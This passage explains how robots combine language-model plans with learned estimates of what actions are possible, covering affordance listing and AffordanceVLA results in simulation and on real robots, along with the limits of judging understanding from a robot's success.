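The first number comes from a language model and measures how well the skill's description continues the text. The second comes from what Gao and colleagues call visual value functions, which take the camera image as input. The robot system learned these by trial and error, with a reward for each success, so a skill's value approximates its chance of working from where the robot stands.

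Here is an invented case in which someone has spilled a drink and the sponge is out of sight.

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

Going by the language model's score alone, the robot would try to pick up the sponge and close its gripper on nothing. The product of the two scores is higher for finding a sponge, so the robot does that first. Once the sponge is within reach, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85 and the language model's score for that step to 0.60. The product is then 0.51, and the robot picks up the sponge. The system repeats this process until the language model's highest-scoring continuation is that the task is done.

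The researchers tested 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. With Google's text-only PaLM, the robot chose a suitable plan for 84% of them and carried it out successfully for 74%. Without its learned estimates of the chances of success, the robot chose a suitable plan for 67%. This comparison is fairer than most because the language model, its size and its training text stay the same, and only the robot's experience changes.

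The experience, however, added knowledge of what the robot can currently do. This is close to Gibson's idea of an affordance, since the same sponge can be picked up from one spot but not another, or by one arm but not another. This knowledge doesn't cover what happens afterwards. The robot could estimate that it is likely to grasp a glass successfully and still leave it where someone will knock it over.

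### Listing the possible actions before planning

Recent systems predict affordances as a separate step. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) defines an affordance as a pairing of a situation and an action in which the actual result is close enough to the intended one. For example, "pick up the block" is afforded when a robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room and would close on air.

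The researchers argue that listing affordances first shortens the search for a plan. If a task needs one particular sequence of L actions and there are n actions to choose from at each step, random search takes about nᴸ attempts. Restricting the search to k afforded actions reduces this to about kᴸ. For a four-step task with 20 actions, 5 of them afforded, that is 625 attempts instead of 160,000. But leaving a necessary action off the list makes the task impossible, so the researchers also analyse a version that occasionally tries unlisted actions.

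In their experiment, a text-only language model predicted what would happen in a simulated world of three blocks, where the task was to move the blocks close together. When the system searched over all actions, it found no successful plan within its budget of four simulations. The search scored 3.75 when the language model first listed the possible actions, and 5.0 with a perfect list. The text-only model therefore had usable knowledge of what could be done, but this knowledge helped only when the program prompted the model for it separately. Similarly, GPT-4's plans on the MacGyver problems improved when it listed each object's uses first.

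Part of the gain may also come from the researchers' knowledge of blocks. The prompt for listing actions described the rules of the block world, for instance that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it, while the search over all actions received four worked examples. The results are averages of only four runs.

*AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) builds affordance prediction into the robot's own model. It starts from Pi0, which converts a picture and an instruction directly into movements, and adds a part that first predicts which object to handle, where to touch it, and the object's three-dimensional shape and position. This part learned from 8.8 million labelled picture examples. The whole system then trained on simulated robot data with affordance labels, and finally on the target tasks.

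The paper includes controls that many robot studies omit. The table gives results on two simulated tests. LIBERO measures the share of tasks completed, and CALVIN measures the average number of instructions completed in a row, out of five.

| System | LIBERO (%) | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 94.4 | 3.84 |
| Pi0 with the extra robot data, no affordance prediction | 92.4 | 3.93 |
| Affordance prediction without the extra robot data | 86.2 | 3.81 |
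| Both, but the three predictions can't share information | 90.3 | 3.89 |
| Full system | 95.8 | 4.33 |

Yu and colleagues write that the extra robot data alone gave a marginal improvement, but it lowered the score on LIBERO by two points. The version that learned affordances from millions of picture examples of where to touch things, without that robot data, did worse still and scored below Pi0 on all four of the study's simulated tests. Only the full combination clearly improved on Pi0, and it gained much more on CALVIN than on LIBERO.

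A robot can also be robust without affordance prediction. On a test that changes camera angles, lighting, wording and layout, the full system raised Pi0's score from 45.5% to 62.9%, while Pi0.5, a later model in the same family, scored 84.2%.

On a real robot, the differences were larger. Each task had 15 trials. In eight basic tasks, such as closing a microwave, Pi0 succeeded in 85 of 120 trials and the new system in 106. Nine of the 21 extra successes came from one task, picking up a duck. In the harder tests, the robot faced the same scene with different instructions, such as taking something from a drawer or closing the drawer. Pi0 succeeded in 24 of 60 trials and the new system in 53.

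With a toaster, Pi0 often closed its gripper as if to pick something up instead of pressing the button. The models in Sattigeri's study also failed to choose "push" until the prompt named the button, but Pi0's instruction did mention pressing, so its failure came from ignoring the words. Yu and colleagues hypothesize that training on movements alone gradually weakens what the model learned about language, and that predicting affordances protects it. The real-robot trials compared the full system only with Pi0, so they can't separate the effect of affordance prediction from that of the extra data.

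### What success in action shows, and what it hides

Robot trials avoid some of the problems with written tests, such as wrong labels and good answers being outscored by more probable words, because the result depends on what physically happens, such as whether a drawer opens when the robot pulls on it. They also test the particular case, including the drawer's weight and the gripper's reach. They reveal errors of degree too, since a model can answer correctly that a glass is fragile without knowing how hard a gripper can squeeze it.

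Khetarpal and colleagues prove something stronger. An agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals must have encoded a model of what its afforded actions do, and an observer could in principle extract that model from its choices. The result assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other. For an agent that always chooses as well as possible on tasks of up to n steps, the error in any extracted probability is at most

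1 / (2√n).

With n = 100, the error is at most 0.05. With n = 3, it can be as large as 0.29, so a 20% chance of breaking would be hard to tell from a 50% chance. Robots in current studies are far from the ideal case. In the longest of Yu and colleagues' real tasks, picking up three pieces of rubbish in turn, the new system picked up the third piece in 46.7% of trials, against 6.7% for Pi0. A robot can therefore succeed at a few short tasks with only a very rough idea of what its actions do.

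A failed action is also hard to interpret. The robot may have misjudged what the object allows, but it may also have misunderstood the instruction, failed to see the object or slipped. Researchers can remove some of these causes, but doing so changes what the test measures. When Gao and colleagues used their fine-tuned model to help a robot follow ten instructions, such as moving the most fragile object aside, successes rose from four to nine. They had made sure that every movement worked, so the test measured whether the system could choose the right object from a picture.

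Success can also mislead, because a robot that has practised closing a microwave may repeat a learned movement without representing the hinge, just as a language model may repeat a familiar phrase about glasses. Researchers can check for this by changing how an object behaves but not how it looks, for instance by filling a light box with sand or latching the microwave door. When the door doesn't move, a robot that relies on a practised movement will keep pushing, while one that has learned what its pushes do should change its grip, force or plan.
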